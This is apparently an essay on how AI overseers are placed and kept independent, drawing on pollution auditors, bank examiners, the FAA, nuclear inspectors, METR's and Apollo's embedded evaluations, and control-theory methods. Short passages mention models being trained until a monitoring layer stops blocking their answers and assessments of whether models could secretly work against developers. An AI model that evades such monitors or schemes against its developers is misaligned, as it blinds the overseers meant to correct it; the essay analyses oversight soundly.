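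*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) separates two kinds of work. The *task layer* contains the job that the AI does or assists with, the people who use the AI, and their organization. The *oversight layer* contains the work of watching that job and stepping in, with its own staff, tools and organization. In the paper's example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans and emergency doctors act on its results. A senior radiologist checks the doctors' diagnoses, and safety officers watch for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy.

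The oversight layer surrounds the task layer, and both are socio-technical. The description therefore includes the overseers' skill, authority, workload and incentives, whereas Basir includes mainly a policy and a list of official roles. The boundary between the layers separates roles, so the same person can work in both. For example, a radiologist who uses the tool and overrules one of its results works in both layers within a minute. This makes correction fast, but the radiologist then has to catch their own mistakes, which is one argument for a separate overseer.

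Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form for organizations to fill in and tried it on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. A model with only a policy π would not have shown this, because π specifies the intervention but not who is supposed to make it.

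Gaube and colleagues describe the oversight process as a conventional feedback loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They acknowledge that working with AI can erode the overseers' expertise, but they discuss this among the open challenges and do not include it in the loop.

| | Basir | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the described system | The AI, its users and their working habits | The AI, its users, the overseers and both organizations |
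| Left out of the feedback loop | People's reactions to the governing rules | The AI's effect on the overseers' skills |
| Source of the goals | A governance board, advised by a council of affected groups | Goals of oversight that the organization writes down |

The frameworks also differ in how far they let people question the system's boundary and goals. Suppose patients wait too long in the emergency department because it has too few doctors. If the hospital defines its system as the AI tool and its users, overseers may improve the tool's accuracy for years without making the waits much shorter. Basir's council gives patients a place to raise this problem, but the framework's interventions mostly adjust the AI or its supervision. Gaube and colleagues allow overseers to change the organization around the AI, which could include hiring doctors, but their form has no standard entry for who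 chose the goals. A hospital could combine the two by letting the council help set the goals and letting overseers change the organization as well as the AI.

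## Where to place an overseer: independence against access

A hospital that has written down who oversees its AI tools must still decide who those people work for. Safety officers on its own staff can walk into any ward and read any record, but the hospital pays them and can dismiss them. A government inspector has less to fear from the hospital but sees mainly what staff show them on the day of the visit.

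An overseer with more access to a system tends to have less independence, because the people who run the system control most of the ways to examine it. Below, "inside" and "outside" describe where an overseer works and whom it answers to, not Smith and Stirling's two styles of governing.

### Six kinds of dependence

An overseer can depend on the organization it watches in at least six ways:

- Pay: bad news may cost the overseer its income.
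- Appointment: the organization chooses its overseer and can choose a more lenient one next time.
- Information: the overseer learns only what the staff decide to mention.
- Tools: the overseer works with the organization's computers, instruments or test equipment.
- Career: the overseer hopes to work there later, or needs its goodwill to be promoted.
- Power to publish: the organization can cut, delay or forbid a report.

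More access can be worth some loss of independence. Suppose an outside inspector notices 20% of a company's serious problems and reports 95% of those, while a resident inspector notices 80% but reports only 60% of those. Out of 100 problems, the outsider reports 19 and the resident reports 48. The resident would report fewer than the outsider only if they reported less than about 24% of the problems they noticed.

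However, a dependent overseer's silence can mislead people. Suppose a company is equally likely to have one serious problem or none, and the resident finds nothing to report. Someone who believes that residents report everything they notice will put the chance of a problem at 17%, when it is 34%. A clean report from the outsider leaves the chance at 45%, but few people would find it very reassuring.

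*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few firms each have a lot to gain from favourable rules, while millions of consumers each lose a little, so the firms put far more effort into influencing the regulator. A regulator can also be captured without lobbying or bribes, by learning from an industry and coming to share its view of risk.

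### Sawaf's case for separation

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that AI developers cannot govern themselves, however the arrangement is adjusted. Sawaf holds that governance, the exercise of authority, oversight and accountability, requires two parties. People can do some activities to themselves, since a selfie is still a photograph, but a football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing, and drivers who issue their own licences aren't licensed.

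Sawaf's other argument, about error, is that an AI system could catch every violation of its principles in its own output and still be unable to verify that its checks were sound, because whatever made the system drift would make the checks drift too. Sawaf allows two exceptions: a checker that is trivially independent of what it checks, such as a thermostat measuring a room, and a checker whose failures are independent of the system's.

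Regulators have the opposite problem. Under the EU's AI Act, they learn about AI systems through what developers report, so heavier penalties would not let them see a system at work. Sawaf places threats on a spectrum that runs from harm to a single user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems taking serious actions that nobody authorized. A framework passes Sawaf's test only if it works against all of these threats at once. Developers' safety policies, government regulation and schemes that reward honest disclosure all fail because each needs the developer's cooperation.

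Sawaf therefore proposes a "judgment layer" between an AI system and its users. Each request would pass through the layer before reaching the system, and each answer or action would pass through it before taking effect. A body that did not answer to the developer would run the layer and enforce rules written by governments, and others could inspect its decisions. The layer would be separate from the system but connected to it while it ran, so regulators would no longer have to choose between access and independence.

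The referee comparison is less decisive than it looks. In ultimate, a team sport played with a flying disc, the players call their own fouls, even at world championships. This works partly because an opponent who saw the same play can dispute the call. A developer testing its own model has no such opponent, so Sawaf is right to distrust the arrangement. But there could be several ways to provide one, such as giving employees a protected right to object or having a rival company repeat the tests.

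Similarly, the argument from the meaning of "governance" may show that a developer's internal safety work shouldn't be called governance, but that work can still prevent harm, just as an airline's safety department can prevent crashes whatever people call it. Sawaf accepts that safety engineering is valuable and should continue.

Sawaf also cites courts, financial audits, drug approval, bank supervision and professional licensing as instances of the principle that no entity should judge itself. In several of these, someone else makes the final judgement but is only partly separate, because they depend on the organization they judge for information or money. The American drug regulator judges trials that the manufacturer usually designs and pays for. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of a company's board has chosen the auditor, but the company still pays. The international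 Basel III rules let some large banks calculate their risks with their own models, subject to a supervisor's approval.

The argument from shared error is the strongest of the three, but separate ownership does not guarantee that an overseer will make different mistakes from the system it guards. Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers make overlapping mistakes, so a judgment layer built around a language model could have the same blind spots as that system.

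A connected layer would also become an embedded overseer. If it kept blocking a developer's product, the developer would have a reason to train its model on the blocked answers until they passed. This could hide a problem without removing it, as with Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning. Users would learn to rephrase their requests. Legal separation would keep the developer from firing the layer's staff, but it would not stop anyone from adapting to the layer. Each time the developer added a new tool or type of output, the layer's operators would need to learn what it did, most likely from the developer.

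The layer fails Sawaf's own all-or-nothing standard because it covers only systems on public networks, not models that people run on their own computers. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, so much deliberate misuse, the middle of the spectrum, would never pass through the layer. Hardly any real institution could meet that standard, which is a reason to compare imperfect arrangements by how much they catch.

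### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. According to 3ie, an organization that promotes evaluations of development programmes, 233 of them entered a new four-part system and the rest kept the old one.

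1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

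Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

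Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. Auditors had much the same access to the plants in both systems, which makes this an unusually clean test of independence. However, the fixed fee may also have paid for more careful measurement.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because the treated plants got all four together. The back-checks also relied on a second team being able to put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. An assessment of whether a company manages its risks well is harder to repeat.

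### Examiners with offices in the banks

American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of these banks and had staff working in offices on their premises. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked the finance professor David Beim to carry out a review, as Beim (2014) told a Senate committee.

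The review found that many supervisors were too deferential. Some interviewees told Beim that "excessive deference" had made supervisors less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them, according to a passage quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2014). Bloomberg News reported that examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs and often thought a non-confrontational style would help. In excerpts published by CU Times (2014), examiners said it was demoralizing when a bank complained about them and their managers seemed not to support them.

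One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers at the New York Fed asked Beim to take this remark out of his report, but he refused.

These examiners depended on the bankers for information and on their own managers for support and promotion, though the banks did not pay them, choose them or decide what they could publish. Central payment and random assignment, the remedies used in Gujarat, would have done little to reduce either dependence. The request to delete the remark suggests that an overseer's own employer can also threaten its freedom to speak.

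Beim's evidence came from interviews, with no comparison group of examiners who worked from the Fed's own building. It shows that deference existed, but not how much of it came from having an office in the bank.

### Boeing's representatives of the regulator

Aviation regulators go further than using resident examiners by having the manufacturer's own employees do much of the regulatory work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of Boeing's staff to approve designs on its behalf.

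Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The House transportation committee's final report (September 2020) found that the FAA's arrangement for overseeing Boeing created inherent conflicts of interest. In a 2016 company survey the committee obtained, 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

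The FAA had once appointed such representatives itself, but under rules it introduced in the 2000s, Boeing selected and managed them. They knew the aircraft as well as anyone, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The FAA's own engineers were independent of Boeing but knew much less about the aircraft. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how MCAS worked, partly because Boeing had presented it in fragments. A regulator that delegates checking can also lose the skill to do it, like the operators who only watch an automated plant.

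At the end of 2020 Congress restored the FAA's power to approve the individual representatives and prohibited companies from interfering with their work, but it did not end delegation. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, during which flying became much safer, so delegation alone cannot explain the two crashes.

### Seven years at one reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at most operating nuclear power plants. Federal regulations require the owner to give them rent-free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The NRC pays their salaries and is funded largely by fees on plant owners, but no owner can reduce an inspector's salary by withholding a fee.

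The NRC normally limits an inspector to seven years at one site, so that familiarity with the staff doesn't weaken the inspector's judgement. But each move also loses the inspector's knowledge of that particular plant. If an inspector needs a year to learn a plant, learning takes up about 14% of a seven-year posting and half of a two-year one.

Rotation doesn't protect the rest of the agency. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure water. An NRC task force found that the agency had failed to put together information it already had about the plant. The NRC's inspector general criticized officials at headquarters, who did not live near the plant or work alongside its engineers, for letting the owner postpone a shutdown for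 inspection. The inspector general attributed that decision largely to a wish to limit the owner's costs.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun to invite resident overseers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners but, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, admitted that the parallel was imperfect. A major difference is that bank examiners have a legal right to be in the banks they examine.

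Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. For similar reasons, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what this team sees.

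The six kinds of dependence give a mixed picture.

METR is funded by donations, not by Anthropic. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies do give it free tokens, the units in which they bill for model use. However, Anthropic chose METR, and METR uses Anthropic's equipment. The influence of career prospects is harder to judge, but few employers other than AI companies need the skills of METR's staff.

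Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that they agreed on in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks those cuts were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they contained. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

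METR depends on companies in a subtler way. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with companies and that this influenced how it worked. Companies could withdraw without a public announcement. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor relevant enough to its main assessment. It stood by its conclusions and disclosed these influences alongside them, whereas Beim had to draw a similar reliance on good relationships out of New York Fed examiners in interviews after a crisis.

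Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would be close to the central pool in Gujarat.

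### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a different subject, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

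These assessors have much less freedom to look around than METR's team at Anthropic. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. None of the assessors can read Slack, where employees message each other. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

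Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees matter because they reveal an assessor's blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

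The assessors also depend on employees whose careers could suffer for talking to them. OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators. Thezvi writes that the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

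The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assessor has an obvious reason to please the company it assesses if that company might one day buy it.

A narrow assignment has advantages. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and a team with one well-defined question may answer it more thoroughly than a team that examines the whole company. However, thezvi points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. There may also be no one responsible for finding a problem that falls between the four subjects.

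| Overseer | Who pays | Who may redact or delay its findings | Who can end its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors in Gujarat's new system | A central pool | Not the plant | Not the plant |
| Resident bank examiners | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |
| Boeing's FAA representatives | Boeing | Boeing could put pressure on them | Boeing or the FAA |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | The NRC, from compulsory fees | The NRC | The NRC |
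| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with tokens from companies | Anthropic, in categories fixed in advance | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No settled system; METR relies on donors | OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for delays | OpenAI, when the agreed period ends or by withdrawing |

The AI arrangements differ most from bank and nuclear inspection in the last column. A bank can complain about its examiner but has no right to refuse the examiner access. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep letting evaluators in, so even an evaluator with excellent terms has to consider whether a harsh report will end its access.

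### What the evaluators have published

METR has nevertheless published results that the companies probably did not want. In May 2026, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of AI doing AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report as the two had discussed.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the company's August report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models at the time was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate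 just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both versions put the speed-up below two, but an outsider with only the public one could not have known how close the figure was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the same day, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied unpublished data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

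Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would have helped other companies go faster. He also notes that the study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

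Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. This is better because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but Gujarat's regulator had a much stronger check, a second reading of the same chimney. A comparable back-check would let another evaluator, under the same secrecy rules, examine a random sample of the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR. More people would then hold the company's secrets, which would increase the risk of a leak. METR has reported two security incidents this year, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

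### Auditors by December 31, and by law from 2028

Two recent steps go beyond invitations. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to measure those controls against.

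Illinois has gone further, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. But a legal duty to have an audit does little to settle who chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's plants were also legally required to have audits, and while they chose and paid their own auditors, most of the plants that exceeded the particle limit passed.

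Illinois could copy parts of the Gujarat reform at little expense. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a state office could pay auditors from it at a fixed rate. Random assignment would be harder, because few organizations can assess an advanced AI model and most of them already work with several developers. If only four auditors are qualified and three have contracts with the developer, only one is left to assign. A state could start by limiting how many years an auditor stays with one developer, as the NRC does with its inspectors, and by paying to train new auditors.

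## Methods for steering from inside

An outside auditor can tell an overseer where it has gone wrong, but the overseer still has to decide what to do next from inside the system. A ship's pilot is in the same position. The pilot works out where the ship is while the current carries it, and may turn the wheel slightly to see how the ship responds. The pilot also keeps well clear of the rocks in case the chart is wrong, and heads for another harbour if a storm closes the first. Engineers, ecologists and planners have developed methods for each of these tasks, with very uneven success.

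### Finding one's own position

A robot in an unfamiliar building needs a map to work out its position, but it must know its position to build the map. Robotics researchers call this problem *simultaneous localization and mapping*. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey (2006), in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, explain that the solution is to estimate the positions of the robot and the landmarks around it together.

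If a robot's estimate of its own position is 2 metres too far east, it will place every landmark it sees about 2 metres too far east as well. The method works because these shared errors link the landmarks to one another, although researchers at first tried to ignore them to save computing. The distances between landmarks stay accurate, and correcting one landmark's position also corrects the others. The relative map keeps improving with more observations, but Durrant-Whyte and Bailey note that mathematicians had proved this only for the simplest class of models.

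Absolute positions don't improve in the same way. A robot 10 metres along a corridor measures 5 metres to a door at 15 metres, and a robot at 110 metres gets the same reading from a door at 115. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) gives the general result that no measurement between a robot and its landmarks can reveal an equal shift in all their positions.

Suppose the robot's estimate of its own position has a variance (average squared error) of 4, and its distance sensor has a variance of 0.25. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the landmark's position is their sum, 4.25. A perfect distance sensor would lower it only to 4. Now suppose the robot gets one reading of its own position from outside, perhaps from a satellite, with a variance of 1. The two estimates of its position combine to give

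$$\frac{1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 0.8,$$

and the landmark's variance drops to 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. One mediocre external fix does far more good than a flawless internal instrument.

A single fixed point may not be enough, however. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) shows that when a robot measures its distance to radio beacons, fixing one beacon's true position determines the map's position but not its orientation, because the whole map could still rotate around that beacon without changing any reading. Fixing a second beacon determines the orientation too.

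Robots can't get the missing information by exchanging maps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Distributed Invariant EKF SLAM with Point and Object Features*, designed a method for robots that do this. Their estimates improve, but six things remain undetermined however much the robots share: three directions in which the whole map could shift and three in which it could turn. Xu and colleagues designed the method to preserve this uncertainty, because approximations in older methods can make a robot more certain about these quantities without evidence.

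Exchanging estimates can also create false confidence. Suppose one robot sends another an estimate with a variance of 4, and the second robot later sends the same estimate back. If the first robot treats it as independent evidence, it will calculate a variance of 2, although it has learned nothing. Xu and colleagues use a safer rule called *covariance intersection*, which averages the precision of two reports instead of adding it, so two reports with a variance of 4 give a combined variance of 4.

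A central bank can make the same mistake when it asks professional forecasters whether they expect inflation to reach its target. If the forecasters start from the bank's forecast, their agreement partly reflects the bank's opinion. The overseers in earlier examples learned most from references they had not produced, such as the counters in the hospital's soap dispensers or the national test that Kentucky's schools had no reason to prepare for.

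How much a reference helps depends on where the error lies. If the robot's position had a variance of 0.1 and its distance sensor a variance of 4, the same external fix would reduce the landmark's variance only from 4.1 to 4.09, so it would make more sense to get a better sensor. Some decisions don't need absolute positions. An inspector deciding which of two factories to visit first only has to know which is more dangerous. Unlike a lighthouse, which doesn't move when a pilot takes a bearing on it, a school test may stop being a good reference once officials start to use it.

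### Acting in order to learn

In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term *dual control* for situations in which every action both moves the system and produces information about how it responds. The best action for controlling the system is often not the best one for learning about it.

Suppose that an engineer wants an output of 1 and that the output is b times the action u. The engineer doesn't know b, but believes it has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected squared error is

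$$E\big[(bu-1)^2\big] = (u-1)^2 + u^2.$$

The first term is the error from aiming off target, and the second is the error from not knowing b. An engineer who treated the best guess of b as certain would choose u = 1 and get an expected squared error of 1, the same as doing nothing. The best single action is u = 0.5, which halves the error. Klenske and Hennig (2015) derive the general formula for this cautious choice in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*.

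Caution has a hidden cost if the engineer has to act again. Each output also contains some random noise, so a small action gives only a faint indication of b. With a noise variance of 0.25 and normally distributed errors, the choices compare as follows. (The errors leave out the noise itself, which adds the same amount every time.)

| First action | Expected squared error now | Remaining variance of b | Expected squared error in a later round |
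|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

With one later round, an action of 0.6 gives a total of 0.91, slightly better than the cautious action's 0.92. With ten later rounds, if the engineer learns nothing more during them, the bold action of 1 is the best of the three, with a total of 3.9 compared with 4.7 for the cautious action.

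A cautious controller can even stop learning. If the variance of b were 99, the best single action would be 0.01. This would only reduce the variance to about 95, so the next action would be nearly as small. An action of 1 would have reduced the variance to about 0.25. Klenske and Hennig call this problem by its established name, the "turn-off phenomenon".

Finding the ideal balance is extremely hard, so engineers usually rely on approximations. Even for a two-round example, Klenske and Hennig had to simulate many random cases to calculate it. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an exact solution for a class of systems with a single input whose effect is unknown. While data are scarce, the controller adds some random variation to its actions. Once it has enough data, it stops experimenting and treats its best estimate as correct. Rantzer focuses on the input's effect because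 the only way to learn it is to use the input.

A central bank cannot learn how the economy responds to interest-rate changes it never makes. But its experiments cost other people money, and Lucas's critique implies that varying policy to estimate the economy's response might change that response. Temporary trials can also mislead, because firms respond differently to a tax credit they expect to end.

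### Keeping mistakes correctable

Experiments are safer when the experimenter can undo them. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) explained why new technologies are hard to undo. While a technology is young, society could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that waiting for more laboratory knowledge may not help, since many effects appear only once a technology is in wide use.

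Collingridge had little faith in better predictions, so he wanted people to choose technologies they could be wrong about without serious harm. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several of his recommendations, including keeping alternatives alive, preferring options with low fixed costs and building many small units instead of a few large ones.

Suppose a city can build one large waste plant for 100 million or ten small ones for 12 million each. The large plant saves 20 million if the technology works. If it doesn't, the city loses 100 million on the large plant, but only 24 million if it builds two small ones, discovers the problem and stops. The small plants are the better choice when the chance of failure is above about 21%. This assumes the fault shows early. If it took twenty years to appear, the city would have built all ten small plants and would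 lose 120 million.

Collingridge also described a trap called the "hedging circle". Energy planners who fear shortages assume that demand will grow quickly and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast seems to have been right. The planners may conclude that their caution saved the country from blackouts, when they helped to create the demand. As with Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies, comparing the forecast with actual demand doesn't reveal the mistake.

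Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for not explaining who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could gain influence over it. His advice to avoid decisions that don't allow small steps is also too strict, since cities need bridges and half a bridge is useless. The advice works better as a warning that an irreversible choice needs stronger evidence. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so it has good reason to test a model more thoroughly before releasing it for download.

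### Policies as experiments

*Adaptive management* combines learning and correction in managing natural resources. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set out the approach in a 1978 book. In *Adaptive management of renewable resources* (1986), Carl Walters argued for "actively adaptive, probing, deliberately experimental policies". According to an introduction to Walters's approach, managers cannot study an undisturbed stock first and choose a policy afterwards, because fishing changes the ages and genes of the fish and the species they live among. The same reasoning applies to every embedded overseer.

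American officials have used the method to set duck-hunting rules since 1995. They keep several competing models of the duck population, and each year they shift their confidence towards the models that best predicted the latest count. Suppose two models start out equally credible. In the first, hunting deaths add to natural deaths, and the forecast is 8 million ducks. In the second, fewer ducks die naturally when hunters shoot more, and the forecast is 9 million. If the forecasts have a typical error of half a million and the count is 8.3 million, confidence in the first model rises from 50% to 69%.

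If officials had allowed almost no hunting, both models would have predicted nearly the same number of ducks, and officials would have learned nothing from the count about which model was better. Engineers face the same problem when they control a system too timidly.

Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, regard the duck programme as a rare success, partly because its managers also revised their goal. They had tried to maximize the sustainable harvest, but came to see that hunters valued taking part and enjoying the hunt, which the size of the harvest measured poorly. The programme has not managed to reform the institutions around it. Different authorities still run hunting rules and habitat protection, although a 2012 plan called for integrating the two.

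Most attempts have gone much worse. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 cases and judged most of them failures because no experiment took place. The few experiments that went ahead had serious monitoring problems. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in their review *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles on the subject, of which only 61 claimed to put the method into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. A commentary in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* is slightly more encouraging. By its estimate, perhaps 10 of 50 initiatives led to some policy change, and the few real successes all closely involved fishermen or other affected people.

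These counts are good evidence that agencies find experimental policies hard to carry out, but agencies carried out too few to tell us much about whether the policies work. Walters attributes this difficulty to a shortage of money for monitoring, officials who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the work. Johnson and Pine add that these officials are often responding sensibly to their incentives, because an official who calls a policy an experiment admits that it may fail, and opponents will remember the admission. They rely on experience and argument rather than new data, but their explanation fits the projects that stalled between the plan and the first test.

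They would also use the method less often. It suits recurring decisions that managers have real power over and can change later, such as setting duck-hunting seasons. A decision to build a dam meets hardly any of these conditions.

### Plans tested against many futures

When an agency can't repeat a decision, it can at least run experiments on a computer. *Robust decision making* starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail, whereas planners often forecast the most likely future and choose the plan that suits it best.

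Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. According to the website Uncertain Futures, they examined the agency's 2005 water plan and nine adaptive strategies.

1. A computer model simulated supply and demand month by month under many combinations of climate and other conditions.
2. A statistical search picked out the combinations of assumptions most likely to make the plan miss its goals.
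3. The researchers looked for changes that would help in those conditions, including steps that the agency should take only if later information called for them.

An invented example shows why a plan with such conditional steps can do well. Suppose the agency can rely on groundwater, build a recycling plant now, or rely on groundwater and start building the plant only if the water table falls below a set level. The cost of each option, in millions, depends on the climate.

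| Plan | Wet | Normal | Dry | Largest excess over the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater only | 100 | 110 | 300 | 130 |
| Recycling plant now | 150 | 150 | 170 | 50 |
| Plant only if the water table falls | 105 | 120 | 190 | 20 |

A planner who expected normal weather would choose groundwater alone. The conditional plan always costs more than the cheapest option, but by at most 20 million. It works only if the water table gives enough warning and the agency then actually builds the plant.

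The results can point to a problem nobody had taken seriously. Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013) applied a simplified version to the foothills of California's Sierra Nevada in *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*. In the eastern part, supplies fell short in conditions only slightly drier than the historical record, even with the new sources planners hoped to add. More efficient water use in towns and more storage reduced some of the danger.

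The method protects only against futures that somebody thought to simulate. Unlike the weather, people respond to a water plan. If developers believe the agency will always find more water, they will build more houses, like the builders on the flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example. Analysts can allow for this by making demand in the simulations depend on the plan.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

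An overseer may eventually find that its instruments, rules or goals are at fault. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who denied that scientific knowledge has any perfectly certain starting point, compared people revising it to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without a dry dock. The sailors can replace any plank as long as they have the other planks to stand on while they work.

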